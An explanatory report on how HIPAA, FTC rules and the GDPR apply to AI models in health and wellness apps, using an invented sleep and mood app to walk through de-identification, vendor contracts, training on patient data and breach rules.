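# Privacy and data-protection obligations for AI in health and wellness apps in the United States and the European Union

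## What data and which AI components are at issue?

Health and wellness apps are phone programs that people use to track sleep, exercise, diet, mood, fertility or medication, often together with a watch or wristband. Many now contain machine-learning models that turn those records into a score, a forecast or a conversation. The best-known laws limiting what companies may do with the records are HIPAA (the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, with its privacy, security and breach rules) and the GDPR (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018). Neither law covers information that nobody can reasonably connect to a person, though the two set different tests for that. Records are often still covered by law after a company replaces users' names with codes, depending on where the user lives, who offers the app and what else the record contains.

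### Behavioural data and what a model infers from it

Behavioural data are records of what a person does, such as sleep times, steps, app use, mood entries, typing rhythm and chat messages. Users type in some of it, and phones and watches record the rest automatically. Researchers who use such records to study health call the practice digital phenotyping. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the continuous measurement of individual traits through smartphones and other personal devices.

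An AI model can use behavioural data, such as bedtimes, to estimate whether someone may have a health condition. To build a model that estimates mood, developers train it on people whose mood they already know, usually from a questionnaire, until its output matches those results. They then apply it to people for whom they have only behavioural data. *Passive Screening for Depressive Symptoms Using Daily Wrist Actigraphy and Deep Learning* (Enkhbayar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,160 Hispanic and Latino adults in the US who wore a wrist sensor for seven days. Every 30 seconds, the sensor logged movement, light and whether the wearer was awake; the models received no data about mood. The best of five neural networks scored 0.889 at separating people with higher depressive symptoms from people with normal scores. This is the probability that the model ranks a random person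 with such symptoms above a random person without them, so guessing would give 0.5. False positives were still common, even though the sample was matched so that half of it had symptoms. Fewer ordinary app users have symptoms, so false positives would make up a larger share of the flags among them.

Longer activity records can show a decline before a doctor diagnoses depression. *Physical Activity Trajectories Preceding Incident Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2026) compared Fitbit data from 829 people who later received a first depression diagnosis with data from 3,275 similar people who did not. The first group averaged 7,568 steps a day a year before diagnosis and 7,140 in the month of diagnosis, while the comparison group's average fell only from 8,360 to 8,249. The decline became statistically detectable about four months before diagnosis, when it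 averaged 145 steps a day across hundreds of people. That is far too small a change to identify any one person as depressed.

*Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, followed 3,030 Fitbit wearers. Fewer steps and more irregular sleep were associated with a higher risk of a later depression diagnosis. On a similar scale, where 0.5 is again chance, a model without wearable or genetic data scored 0.637 and the full model scored 0.705. Wearable data accounted for 0.053 of that gain and a genetic risk score for 0.013.

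Phone use is a less reliable guide. Ren and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of calls, texts, screen time, app use and typing, and found no single feature that gave consistent results across studies. Models built for individual patients may do better. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) built separate models to predict daily symptoms in 11 patients with recurrent depression. For eight of the 11, the linear models were more accurate than using the patient's own average as the prediction, in some cases by very little. The team also included gaps in the data as inputs, such as days when the watch recorded nothing, because people may stop using their devices when they feel worse.

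These inferences are somewhat accurate, but their accuracy varies, and a company that makes them will be wrong about many users. Wrong inferences can still cause harm and matter legally, because an incorrect depression score is a statement about somebody's health and the company can act on it.

### An example app

Take an invented sleep and mood app with 30,000 users in the US and 20,000 in the EU. For each user it stores a random code, bedtimes to the minute, hourly step counts, a daily mood score and free-text journal entries. It has three AI components, meaning parts that run or train a machine-learning model, whether on the phone, on the company's servers or at a supplier:

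- A hosted language model answers users' questions. It runs on another company's servers, so the app sends out the question along with recent entries and displays the reply.
- An in-house model scores each user's risk of depression from 0 to 1. The data stays with the company, but the model creates a new piece of information that the user never entered.
- A third-party analytics kit, which is ready-made code inside the app, reports what users open and tap. The supplier's own models then sort users into groups, such as people likely to cancel or to respond to an advert.

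### Who holds the data, and whether it is personal

HIPAA binds two groups of organisations, covered entities and business associates. It does not "follow health data around", as the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu puts it in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*. Covered entities are health plans, claims clearinghouses and care providers that electronically send standard transactions, such as insurance claims. Business associates are contractors that handle identifiable health information for covered entities. When either group holds this information, it is called protected health information, or PHI.

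HIPAA can therefore apply to an app in one setting and not in another. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) worked through several cases in *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016). If a consumer downloads an app and enters her own readings, HIPAA does not bind the developer, even if her doctor recommended the app. HIPAA does bind the developer if the doctor's practice hires it to monitor patients through the app. In another scenario, a developer offers one version of an app for a health plan and another for the public. HIPAA covers only the plan's version, provided that the developer keeps the two sets of data separate. The example app could also have two such versions, with the same bedtimes and risk model in both.

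The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning data that relates to an identified or identifiable person, whether the holder is a hospital or a two-person app studio. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, because one may be able to work out who a record is about when the other cannot. The GDPR calls the organisation that decides why and how to use data the controller, and a supplier that acts on its behalf a processor. If the data is personal for the controller, it is also personal for the processor. The guidelines are a draft of July 7, 2026, and the law blog Inside Privacy (2026) gave October 30 as the end of the public consultation.

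For the 20,000 EU users, then, the GDPR applies from the first bedtime. For the 30,000 Americans, HIPAA probably never applies if the company sells straight to consumers, and other law has to do the work. Four regulators matter here:

- The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces HIPAA.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the FTC counts most app developers as within its reach.
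- The Food and Drug Administration oversees the safety and effectiveness of apps that qualify as medical devices, which is a separate matter from privacy.
- In the EU, national data-protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the EDPB joins them together and issues common guidance.

According to Liu, the FTC fined GoodRx, a drug-discount app, $1.5 million in 2023 for sharing users' prescriptions and conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to. Some states, including Washington and Nevada, have consumer health privacy statutes. A pending federal bill, S. 3097, would move US law closer to the European approach by covering health information regardless of who holds it. A Senate committee advanced the bill by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026.

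### One record in four forms

Suppose a user named Marta Ruiz goes to bed at 01:47 on March 10, 2026. She takes 212 steps between eight and nine that morning and 3,104 over the whole day. She rates her mood 3 out of 10 and writes in her journal, "Awake till two again. Daniel took the kids."

| Form | What the company has | What could lead back to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Coded | 7QK2; March 10, 2026; bed 01:47; hourly steps; mood 3; full journal entry | A lookup table that pairs 7QK2 with her email, or the entry itself |
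| Pseudonymised | The same row, with the names taken out of the journal | The lookup table, which the company keeps separately and guards |
| De-identified, by one HIPAA method | 2026; about five hours' sleep; 3,104 steps; mood 3; no journal, no working code | Possibly the combination of values |
| Anonymous | "In March 2026, 38% of EU users reported a mood of 3 or lower at least once" | Nothing that anyone is reasonably likely to use |

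"Coded" is an everyday word with no legal force of its own, while "pseudonymised" is the GDPR's term. A pseudonymised row can look almost the same as a coded one, because the difference lies mainly in how the company handles the lookup table. The EDPB explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that pseudonymisation weakens the link to a person without trying to cut it completely. Pseudonymised data generally remains personal data for the company that holds the table.

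"De-identified" is the American term, whose meaning differs among HIPAA, the FTC and the states. The row in the table follows Safe Harbor, the HIPAA method that removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including device numbers and every part of a date except the year. Under the other method, Expert Determination, a qualified expert finds and documents that the risk of identification is very small. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains with either method.

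"Anonymous" is the EU term for data outside the GDPR. The EDPB's draft also allows some risk, but the likelihood of identification must be insignificant. A company cannot assume that the third row in the table would qualify, because it still describes one woman's day. If no other row has the same values, the EDPB would expect further analysis before anyone called it anonymous. It gives the example of an app that removes direct identifiers from location records, where a day-long track still shows where somebody sleeps and works. The EDPB also tells companies not to call data "de-identified" while people remain identifiable.

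### From collection to deletion

Marta's record begins on her phone, which sends her bedtime, steps, mood and journal entry to the company, linked to her account. If she lives in Ohio, the rules at this point depend on whether the company runs the app for a clinic or health plan. The GDPR already applies if she lives in Spain, and the company must decide whether a bedtime or a step count is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data.

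The server then swaps her email address for 7QK2 and stores the pair in the lookup table. This protects her from a casual reader of the database, but it changes little for the company, which can still look her up whenever it wants to send a reminder.

Overnight, the in-house model uses Marta's bedtimes and first steps each morning to estimate how long she slept over the last 30 nights, then records a score of 0.71 beside her code. Marta did not supply that score and may never see it. The company needs a lawful ground for producing it and must decide what it may do with a score that could well be wrong.

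At two the next morning she asks the app why she is always tired. The app sends her question and a week of journal entries to the language-model vendor. It can leave out her code, but Daniel's name is still in the text. How the vendor handles the data depends on its terms and on the settings the app company has chosen. OpenAI, for example, does not train on data that business customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. By default, though, it keeps logs for up to 30 days that may contain prompts and responses, and some features store conversations until the customer deletes them. OpenAI offers a special addendum for customers that handle PHI.

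Approved customers can also get zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) notes that some recent deployments of the most advanced models have required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring. It also previews automated checks meant to make such retention unnecessary. OpenAI's terms, however, allow it to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. An app company that promises its users that nobody stores their chats therefore has to keep checking that this is still true. It also needs a contract that fits the vendor's legal role, which may be that of a business associate under HIPAA or a processor under the GDPR.

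Meanwhile, the analytics kit has reported that a phone opened the mood screen at 01:52, sending an identifier derived from the phone's characteristics but no name. The EDPB's draft describes a very similar case, in which an advertising firm receives page visits and a pseudonym based on device fingerprints. The EDPB concludes that the users are identifiable to that firm because the firm can tell them apart and treat them differently. In the US, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers most health apps outside HIPAA, and the FTC treats sharing identifying health information without the user's authorisation as a breach. Under either system, the company must be able to show what Marta agreed to.

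The company retrains the risk model every month on the records of all 50,000 users. Marta's sleep data slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights do not store her record as a readable row, but the EDPB points to attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models. It is therefore an open question for the company whether the model itself counts as personal data. It is also unclear whether people who signed up to track their sleep agreed to let the company train the model on their data.

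When Marta deletes her account in June, the company erases her rows and her line in the lookup table. Her recent chats may remain in the vendor's logs for up to another 30 days, and any stored conversations remain with the vendor until the company deletes them too. The analytics supplier has its own copy of her taps, and the model retains whatever it learned from her sleep data until the company retrains it without that data. If the company had erased only her line in the lookup table, her bedtimes and journal would remain under 7QK2, and Daniel would immediately recognise them as hers.

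## When does HIPAA apply to an AI component?

HIPAA's rules for health data predate modern AI and contain no separate test for it. They cover a model if it handles patient data for an organisation that HIPAA regulates. Those organisations are the ones that take part in electronic billing, and their contractors. This scope goes back to the law's original purpose, which was to keep insurance portable between jobs, standardise electronic billing and fight fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining HIPAA*, calls privacy a "secondary instruction". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, Congress told HHS to write privacy standards only if no separate privacy legislation passed in time.

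### Applying the test

The first step is to check whether a covered entity is involved. A clinic that bills insurers electronically is a covered entity, but a therapist who takes only cash and never sends an electronic claim is not, however sensitive her notes are. The app company may itself be a covered entity if it employs clinicians and bills insurers electronically for their sessions.

If the covered entity is another organization, such as a clinic, the next question is whether the app company handles data on its behalf. HHS suggests that developers look at who their clients are, who pays them, and whether a clinic or health plan directs them to collect or disclose patient information. Exchanging data with a clinic does not by itself mean that a developer is acting for the clinic. In one HHS scenario, a provider and an app developer connect their systems at a patient's request to exchange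 her test results and the information she enters in the app, but the developer is still working only for the patient.

Subcontractors can be business associates too. If the developer is a clinic's business associate, so is the language-model vendor that receives the patients' questions for the developer. A company that sells software to the clinic but has no access to PHI is normally not a business associate. The same could be true of a vendor whose model runs entirely on patients' phones.

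Finally, the data must be individually identifiable health information. Under HIPAA's regulations, this is information that

- a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse has created or received;
- relates to someone's past, present or future health, care or payment for care; and
- identifies the person, or gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify her.

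Protected health information under HIPAA includes bedtimes that a clinic collects to monitor depression, as well as diagnoses. It also includes risk scores that turn out to be wrong. If a developer replaces a patient's name with a code but keeps the table that links the two, the information is still protected.

Marta's mood entry for March 10, a 3 out of 10, can therefore be PHI or not, depending on how she came to use the app:

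| How Marta uses the app | Is the developer's copy PHI? |
|---|---|
| She finds it in an app store and downloads it | No |
| She downloads it and sends her doctor a summary | No, though the doctor's copy is |
| At her request, the app and her clinic exchange data | No |
| Her clinic hires the developer to monitor patients and tells her to install it | Yes |
| Her health plan hires the developer to offer it to members | Yes |

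Suppose the company behind the example app launches a clinic version, and an Ohio clinic enrols 800 patients. The consumer version stays outside HIPAA only while the company keeps the two versions' data separate. If the company uses the clinic patients' PHI in the risk model's monthly retraining, the data is no longer separate, and the company also needs a legal basis for that use.

### What the vendor takes on

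The clinic must sign a business associate agreement with the developer before sending it any data. The developer needs a similar agreement with the language-model vendor. Declining to sign does not exempt a vendor from HIPAA, because its status depends on the work it does.

The regulations prescribe much of the contract. It must state what the vendor may do with PHI and forbid everything else except what the law requires. The vendor must safeguard the data, report any use that the contract does not allow, and help the clinic respond when patients ask to see or correct their records. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI where feasible and keep protecting the rest. With narrow exceptions, the clinic cannot permit the vendor to do anything that would be illegal for the clinic itself. OCR can penalise a vendor directly for going beyond the contract.

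Even for a permitted purpose, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum necessary PHI. Disclosures to health care providers for treatment are exempt, but a software company is not usually a provider. When a patient asks why she is always tired, the app may need to send the language model her question and her recent bedtimes, but it would be hard to justify sending her email address or two years of journal entries. Developers often give models as much context as they can, so this rule can affect product design.

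HIPAA's Security Rule also requires the developer to carry out a risk analysis, an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to the electronic PHI it holds. For the example app, the analysis would cover the training files, the risk model's stored scores, the vendor's logs and any test copies on engineers' laptops.

HIPAA presumes that a disclosure it does not permit is a breach, unless the developer or the clinic can show a low probability that the data was compromised. For example, an engineer might paste the journals of all 800 patients into a personal chatbot account to find out why the model is making errors. This disclosure is not permitted because the developer has no agreement with the chatbot's provider. In assessing the probability, the developer or the clinic must consider how easily the data could identify people, who received it, whether anyone viewed it, and how far they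 have reduced the risk. A low probability would be difficult to show for journals full of relatives' names, which make patients easier to identify.

The developer must tell the clinic without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach, though contracts often set a much shorter limit. The clinic must notify the patients within 60 days of discovery. Because the breach affects at least 500 people, the clinic must also notify HHS within that period. If more than 500 of them live in Ohio, it must also inform the local media.

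### Training on patient data

HIPAA treats training a model on PHI like any other use of PHI, so whether the training is allowed depends on its purpose and on what the contract permits.

Training for the clinic's own operations is the easiest to justify. HIPAA lets covered entities use PHI without asking patients for "health care operations", which include quality improvement as long as the main purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. Suppose the depression model keeps flagging night-shift nurses who are not depressed because they go to bed at odd hours. The clinic can have the developer retrain the model on the clinic's own patients and use the improved version there. A contract can also permit "data aggregation", in which a vendor combines PHI from several covered entities to produce analyses for their operations. Five clinics could use this to compare the model's accuracy for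 their patients.

It is harder to justify training a product that the developer will sell to a sixth clinic or put in its consumer app, because the developer is then working for itself. A contract may let a business associate use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". The regulations do not define that phrase, and vendors can argue that it includes improving their software. Fixing a fault in the service the clinic bought plausibly fits, but developing a new commercial product seems hard to include, since a business associate's role is to do work for someone else.

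The safer course for such a product is to get a signed authorisation from each patient. The authorisation must describe the information, who will use it and for what purpose, and the clinic generally cannot make treatment conditional on signing. If the clinic receives payment for the data, HIPAA generally treats the deal as a sale of PHI, and the authorisation must disclose the payment. Indirect payment counts too, so a discount on the app in exchange for training data could make the arrangement a sale.

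HIPAA has separate rules for research, which it defines as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. This would include a study of whether irregular bedtimes predict a relapse of depression. The clinic can ask patients for authorisation or ask a review board to waive that requirement. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the PHI.

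The clinic could instead provide a limited data set under an agreement that forbids the recipient from identifying or contacting anyone in it. The data set leaves out names, email addresses, device numbers and other direct identifiers, but it may include full dates. The clinic could keep Marta's bedtime of 01:47 on March 10, but it would have to remove Daniel's name because the rule also covers the names of relatives and household members. A limited data set is still PHI, and the clinic can share it only for research, public health or health care operations.

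The other route is to de-identify the data before training. Once the data meets one of HIPAA's two de-identification standards, HIPAA no longer restricts what the developer trains on it. But de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, and HHS's position is that a business associate may do so only if its contract allows it. An agreement that lets the developer use PHI only to run the app for the clinic does not give that permission. Clinics should read any clause that allows de-identification carefully, because if they agree to it without conditions, they have no further say under HIPAA over what the developer builds with the de-identified data.

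### The Security Rule proposal

HHS first published the Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. It proposed a major update on December 27, 2024, mainly in response to the growth in hacking and ransomware, and published the text on January 6, 2025, as *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). HHS's web page about the proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, reports that large breaches affected more than 167 million people in 2023, a record at the time.

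The proposed HIPAA Security Rule explicitly covers AI. According to the insurance broker NFP, HHS wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered entity keeps for functions HIPAA regulates. *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the same passage as applying to any "regulated entity", which includes business associates. A vendor that trains a clinic's model should therefore assume that the passage applies to it too.

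The new duties would be more specific than the current ones. JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* explains that organisations would have to keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including every AI tool that interacts with electronic PHI. Their risk analyses would have to consider the type and amount of data the AI can access, how it uses or discloses the data, and who receives its output. For the example app, the inventory would list the risk model and the hosted language model, and the analysis would have to cover who sees the depression scores. NFP adds that business associates would have to supply a written analysis of their information systems and a certification from an authorised person. Organisations would also need plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours of a loss.

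None of these additions is in force. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments. It had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda now lists the rule as a "long-term action", with final action projected for July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that this date is only a planning estimate, so HHS could finish later or never.

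The current Security Rule remains in effect and already applies to PHI in any electronic medium, so the delay matters less for AI than it might seem. For example, a file of patients' mood scores is still protected if an engineer labels it training data. The current rule does not expressly require an AI inventory, but a developer would struggle to assess the risks to PHI thoroughly without knowing which models use it.

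### Analytics and tracking tools

An analytics kit can also send PHI to a company the patient has never heard of. In a December 2022 bulletin on such tools, revised in March 2024, OCR took the view that information a covered entity's own mobile app collects is generally PHI, including device identifiers, advertising identifiers and location. Under that view, the analytics kit's report that a certain phone opened the mood screen at 01:52 would be PHI in the clinic version of the example app.

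The clinic or developer would then need either a business associate agreement with the analytics supplier or the patient's authorisation. OCR does not accept a cookie banner as authorisation. A supplier's promise to remove identifiers before saving the data is not enough either, because the disclosure has already happened by then. A business associate agreement does not allow the supplier to sort patients into advertising audiences for its own business, because the clinic cannot authorise that use.

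The bulletin also covered web pages that visitors can read without logging in. OCR argued that HIPAA could apply when a tracking tool linked a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to a visit to a page about a particular condition. The 2024 revision made this depend on the reason for the visit. HIPAA would apply if someone read a hospital's cancer pages while looking for a second opinion on a tumour, but not if a student read them for a term paper.

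The American Hospital Association and others sued, and on June 20, 2024, a federal court in Texas vacated this part of the guidance. The court held that an IP address and a page visit are not individually identifiable health information, because they do not reveal whose health, if anyone's, the visit concerns. HHS appealed in August 2024 and withdrew the appeal later that month. The ruling left in place OCR's position on patient portals and apps, where the user has logged in or the clinic already knows who she is. HIPAA may therefore apply to analytics code in a clinic's mood-tracking app but not to the same code on its public page about insomnia.

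### When patients send their records to an app

Patients can also take their data out of HIPAA's protection themselves. HHS has just made this easier by amending the Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA that governs uses and disclosures of PHI and patients' access to it. HHS published the amendments on November 19, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848), and they take effect on January 19, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities have another 180 days to comply. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance date as July 19, 2027.

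The amendments define a "personal health application", which Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, paraphrases as an app that the consumer directs and no covered entity or business associate manages. Pennic's examples include tools in the Medicare App Library. The clinic version of the example app would not qualify, because the company runs it for the clinic. The consumer version probably would if Marta used it to obtain her medical records.

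Under the amended rule, patients' right of access includes receiving their electronic records through such an app, if the covered entity can produce them in the form the app needs. Kristen Valdes, chief executive of the health-data company b.well, calls a request for this kind of delivery a "first party request" in Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). In 2020, a federal court narrowed patients' right to have their records sent to third parties in *Ciox Health v. Azar*, but delivery to a patient's own app now counts as giving the records to the patient.

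Covered entities will have to respond as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, instead of the current 30. They can take one extension of up to 30 days, but Gayed notes that they must explain the delay in writing within the first 15 days. They cannot charge for access through a portal, a personal health application or a certified data connection. They also cannot impose identity checks that hinder the patient's access when a less burdensome check is practicable.

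HHS explains that HIPAA no longer protects health information once an app receives it at the patient's direction, if the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The clinic that sent the records is not responsible if the app later suffers a breach. The clinic also generally cannot refuse the patient's request to send them, even if it knows that the app shares data for research or stores it unencrypted. HIPAA does not limit what the app may do with the records, so it would not prevent the app from training a model on them.

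ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to US users in July 2026, is a large-scale example of this. It lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps and ask questions about them. OpenAI provides the service to users directly, not on behalf of their clinics, so it is not acting as a business associate. If Marta used the clinic version of the sleep app and then had the clinic send her chart to ChatGPT Health, the clinic and OpenAI would each have a copy of her mood score of 3. The clinic's copy would still be PHI, subject to the limits on use and training described above, but HIPAA would not apply to OpenAI's copy.

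When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said it would not use conversations in the product to train its foundation models. HIPAA does not require this commitment, but the FTC might enforce it if OpenAI broke it. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals and signs business associate agreements for it. If Marta's doctor pasted the same chart into that version, HIPAA would apply to OpenAI's copy. Patients may find it hard to tell the two products apart, since both carry the ChatGPT name and can answer the same questions about the same chart.

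## When is data de-identified under HIPAA?

Health data is de-identified under HIPAA if it meets the conditions of either Safe Harbor, which is based on a list of 18 identifiers, or Expert Determination, which is based on a specialist's finding. If its contract permits de-identification, the developer of the example app could use either method to train a commercial model on data from the Ohio clinic's 800 patients without getting each patient's signature.

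Both methods are in 45 CFR 164.514, a section of HIPAA's regulations titled *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR). Under the general standard in paragraph (a), health information falls outside HIPAA if it does not identify anyone and there is no reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. The two methods in paragraph (b) are the only ways to meet that standard. Paragraph (c) lets a covered entity keep a code that leads back to the patient.

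HHS last amended this section in June 2013. According to GAO, the Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026, which are not yet in effect, focus on patients' access and care coordination. The main guide to the section is HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, which OCR issued in 2012 and last reviewed in February 2025. HHS classifies the guidance as final, but it is not legally binding.

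### Safe Harbor

The 18 identifiers fall into seven rough groups:

| Group | What the company must remove |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Official and account numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
| Machines and the internet | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
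| The body | Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints; full-face photographs and comparable images |
| Place | Every area smaller than a state, apart from some three-digit ZIP codes |
| Time | Every part of a date except the year; exact ages over 89 |
| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

The list covers identifiers of the patient and her relatives, employers and household members, but not the names of the people who treat her.

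The date rule applies to any date directly related to the patient, including test dates. Only the year can stay, so January 1, 2009, becomes 2009. Exact ages up to 89 can also stay, but older ages go into a single category of 90 or over, and the company must hide birth years that would reveal an age in that category. HHS gives the example of someone born in 1910 and treated in 2010, whose birth year becomes "on or before 1920".

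The data can keep the state, and it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the ZIP codes that begin with those digits have more than 20,000 residents in total. Otherwise the digits become 000. The record of a patient in Columbus, Ohio, with the ZIP code 43215 could keep 432. The guidance lists 17 prefixes that fail the test, but the list uses the 2000 census, and HHS expects companies to check newer figures. On the guidance page, HHS still promises an update once the results of the 2010 census come out.

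The catch-all at the end of the list is the hardest part to apply. Examples in the guidance include a clinical trial record number, a barcode unique to one patient, and the occupation "current President of State University". Parts of listed identifiers must also be removed, so a company cannot keep a patient's initials or the last four digits of her Social Security number.

It is less clear whether a pattern of behaviour can be an identifying characteristic. HHS describes such a characteristic as anything that distinguishes a person and allows for identification. A month of daily step counts almost certainly distinguishes Marta from the other 799 patients, but it allows identification only if someone else holds the same counts with her name attached, as the maker of her watch might. The guidance has no example of this kind. It is also unclear whether typing rhythm counts as a biometric identifier,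 because the regulation bars biometric identifiers without defining them.

Applied to the example app, the list gives these results:

| What the company holds | What Safe Harbor requires |
|---|---|
| Email address in the lookup table | Remove it |
| 7QK2, the code that the app uses every day | Remove it, or substitute a new random code |
| Device number and IP address from the phone | Remove them |
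| March 10, 2026 | Keep only 2026 |
| Bedtime of 01:47 and hourly step counts | Probably remove the clock times; about five hours' sleep can stay |
| 3,104 steps that day | Keep |
| Mood of 3 and depression score of 0.71 | Keep |
| Journal entry | Remove Daniel's name, then examine what remains |

The mood and depression scores can stay because Safe Harbor removes only identifiers, however sensitive the remaining data. Whether the bedtime can stay is open to interpretation. The guidance does not discuss clock times, but it rules out information "more specific than the year of an event", which arguably includes 01:47. A developer might number the nights from 1 to 30 to preserve their order, though the guidance does not discuss this either. The order matters for training because unordered days could not show the gradual fall in steps that Zhang and colleagues found before a depression diagnosis.

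Journals take the most work to de-identify. HIPAA's standard treats free text like any other field, so a company must remove any listed identifier that is recognisable as one. It must remove Daniel's name if he is Marta's relative or lives with her, but it could keep her therapist's name. In one of HHS's examples, a note that reads only "Newark, NJ" can also stay, because it is unclear whether it refers to the patient's home, a previous doctor or the site of a car accident.

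A patient may still be easy to recognise after names are removed. Suppose a patient writes, "The bus crash is all over the news. I was driving." The entry contains no name, number or date, but many people in the town could identify the writer.

### Actual knowledge

Safe Harbor therefore also requires that the covered entity have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify a patient. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge. In one of its examples, a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the clinic knew the press had covered the birth. Similarly, a clinic that knew about the news reports of the bus crash would have to remove the driver's entry.

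A clinic can read studies on how researchers re-identify health records without gaining the "actual knowledge" that would rule out Safe Harbor. OCR does not expect the clinic to presume that every recipient has the researchers' skills, and its guidance does not include an instruction to test the data. A clinic could therefore share records that a skilled attacker could identify and still satisfy Safe Harbor. But in the guidance's examples, a clinic fails the actual-knowledge condition when the risk of re-identification is so obvious that the clinic must have recognised it.

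A clinic also has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient holds a table or algorithm that can identify the patients. This could be a problem for the app's developer, which wants the de-identified file for its own product but still has the original records as the clinic's contractor. It could easily match the two using 30 days of step counts. HIPAA lets a covered entity keep a means of re-identifying its patients, so the existence of the originals cannot always prevent the data from counting as de-identified. But the guidance does not cover the case where a contractor is also the recipient. It is safer to keep the originals away from the people who train the model and have the developer promise in writing not to match the files. If the developer did identify a patient, that patient's record would become PHI again.

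### Codes and hashes

A clinic may later want to identify the patient behind a de-identified record, perhaps because a researcher spots a dangerous pattern in it. Paragraph (c) allows the clinic to attach a code to the record for this purpose, under two conditions. First, the code must not be derived from information about the patient or otherwise be translatable into her identity. Second, the clinic must use the code only for re-identification and must not disclose the means of re-identification.

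7QK2 meets the first condition because the app generated it at random. It may not meet the second because the app uses it every day to file Marta's records and send her reminders. The clinic could instead assign her a new random code, such as R5518, used only in the de-identified file, and keep the table that links R5518 to her. The file could then include the code without it counting as one of the 18 identifiers.

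Developers often prefer to make codes with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same email address always produces the same string, so two systems can match a user's records without exchanging the address. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but an advertiser with a list of ten million email addresses can hash each one and look for a user's string among the results.

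An ordinary hash of an email address therefore fails the first condition of paragraph (c) because it is derived from information about the individual. HHS also lists a hash made without a secret key as an example of an identifying code under Safe Harbor's catch-all category. Adding a secret key prevents the advertiser from reproducing the hashes, but Safe Harbor still generally does not allow codes derived from PHI. Under the Expert Determination method, an expert may approve a keyed hash if nobody discloses the key, even to the recipient of the data.

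### Expert Determination

Expert Determination can preserve much of what Safe Harbor removes, such as months, clock times and smaller geographic areas. Using generally accepted statistical and scientific methods, the expert must find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results, and the clinic must give OCR that analysis on request.

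No specific degree or certificate qualifies someone as an expert. Statisticians, mathematicians and other scientists may qualify. In an investigation, OCR would look at the person's training and actual experience de-identifying health data. The regulation does not require the expert to be independent of the company that wants the data.

OCR gives no number for "very small" because the risk depends on the recipient as well as the data, so a finding for one recipient does not apply to another. A file of bedtimes might pose little risk on a secure university server if a contract bars the researchers from identifying anyone. The same file might be unacceptable on a public website, or if it went to a company that already tracks the patients' phones.

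The 2012 guidance offers three principles for judging the risk:

- Replicability is how consistently a feature recurs for the same person. A birth date never changes, while blood glucose varies from one test to the next.
- Data source availability concerns which outside sources hold the same feature together with people's names, and who can consult them. Voter rolls are one such source. In the guidance's example, North Carolina's was free while Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.
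- Distinguishability is how far the feature sets a person apart. By the estimates that HHS cites, full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents. Year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%.

A recipient can put a name to a record only if the record is distinctive, a second source contains names, and there is some way to link the two. The risk of re-identification rises with all three.

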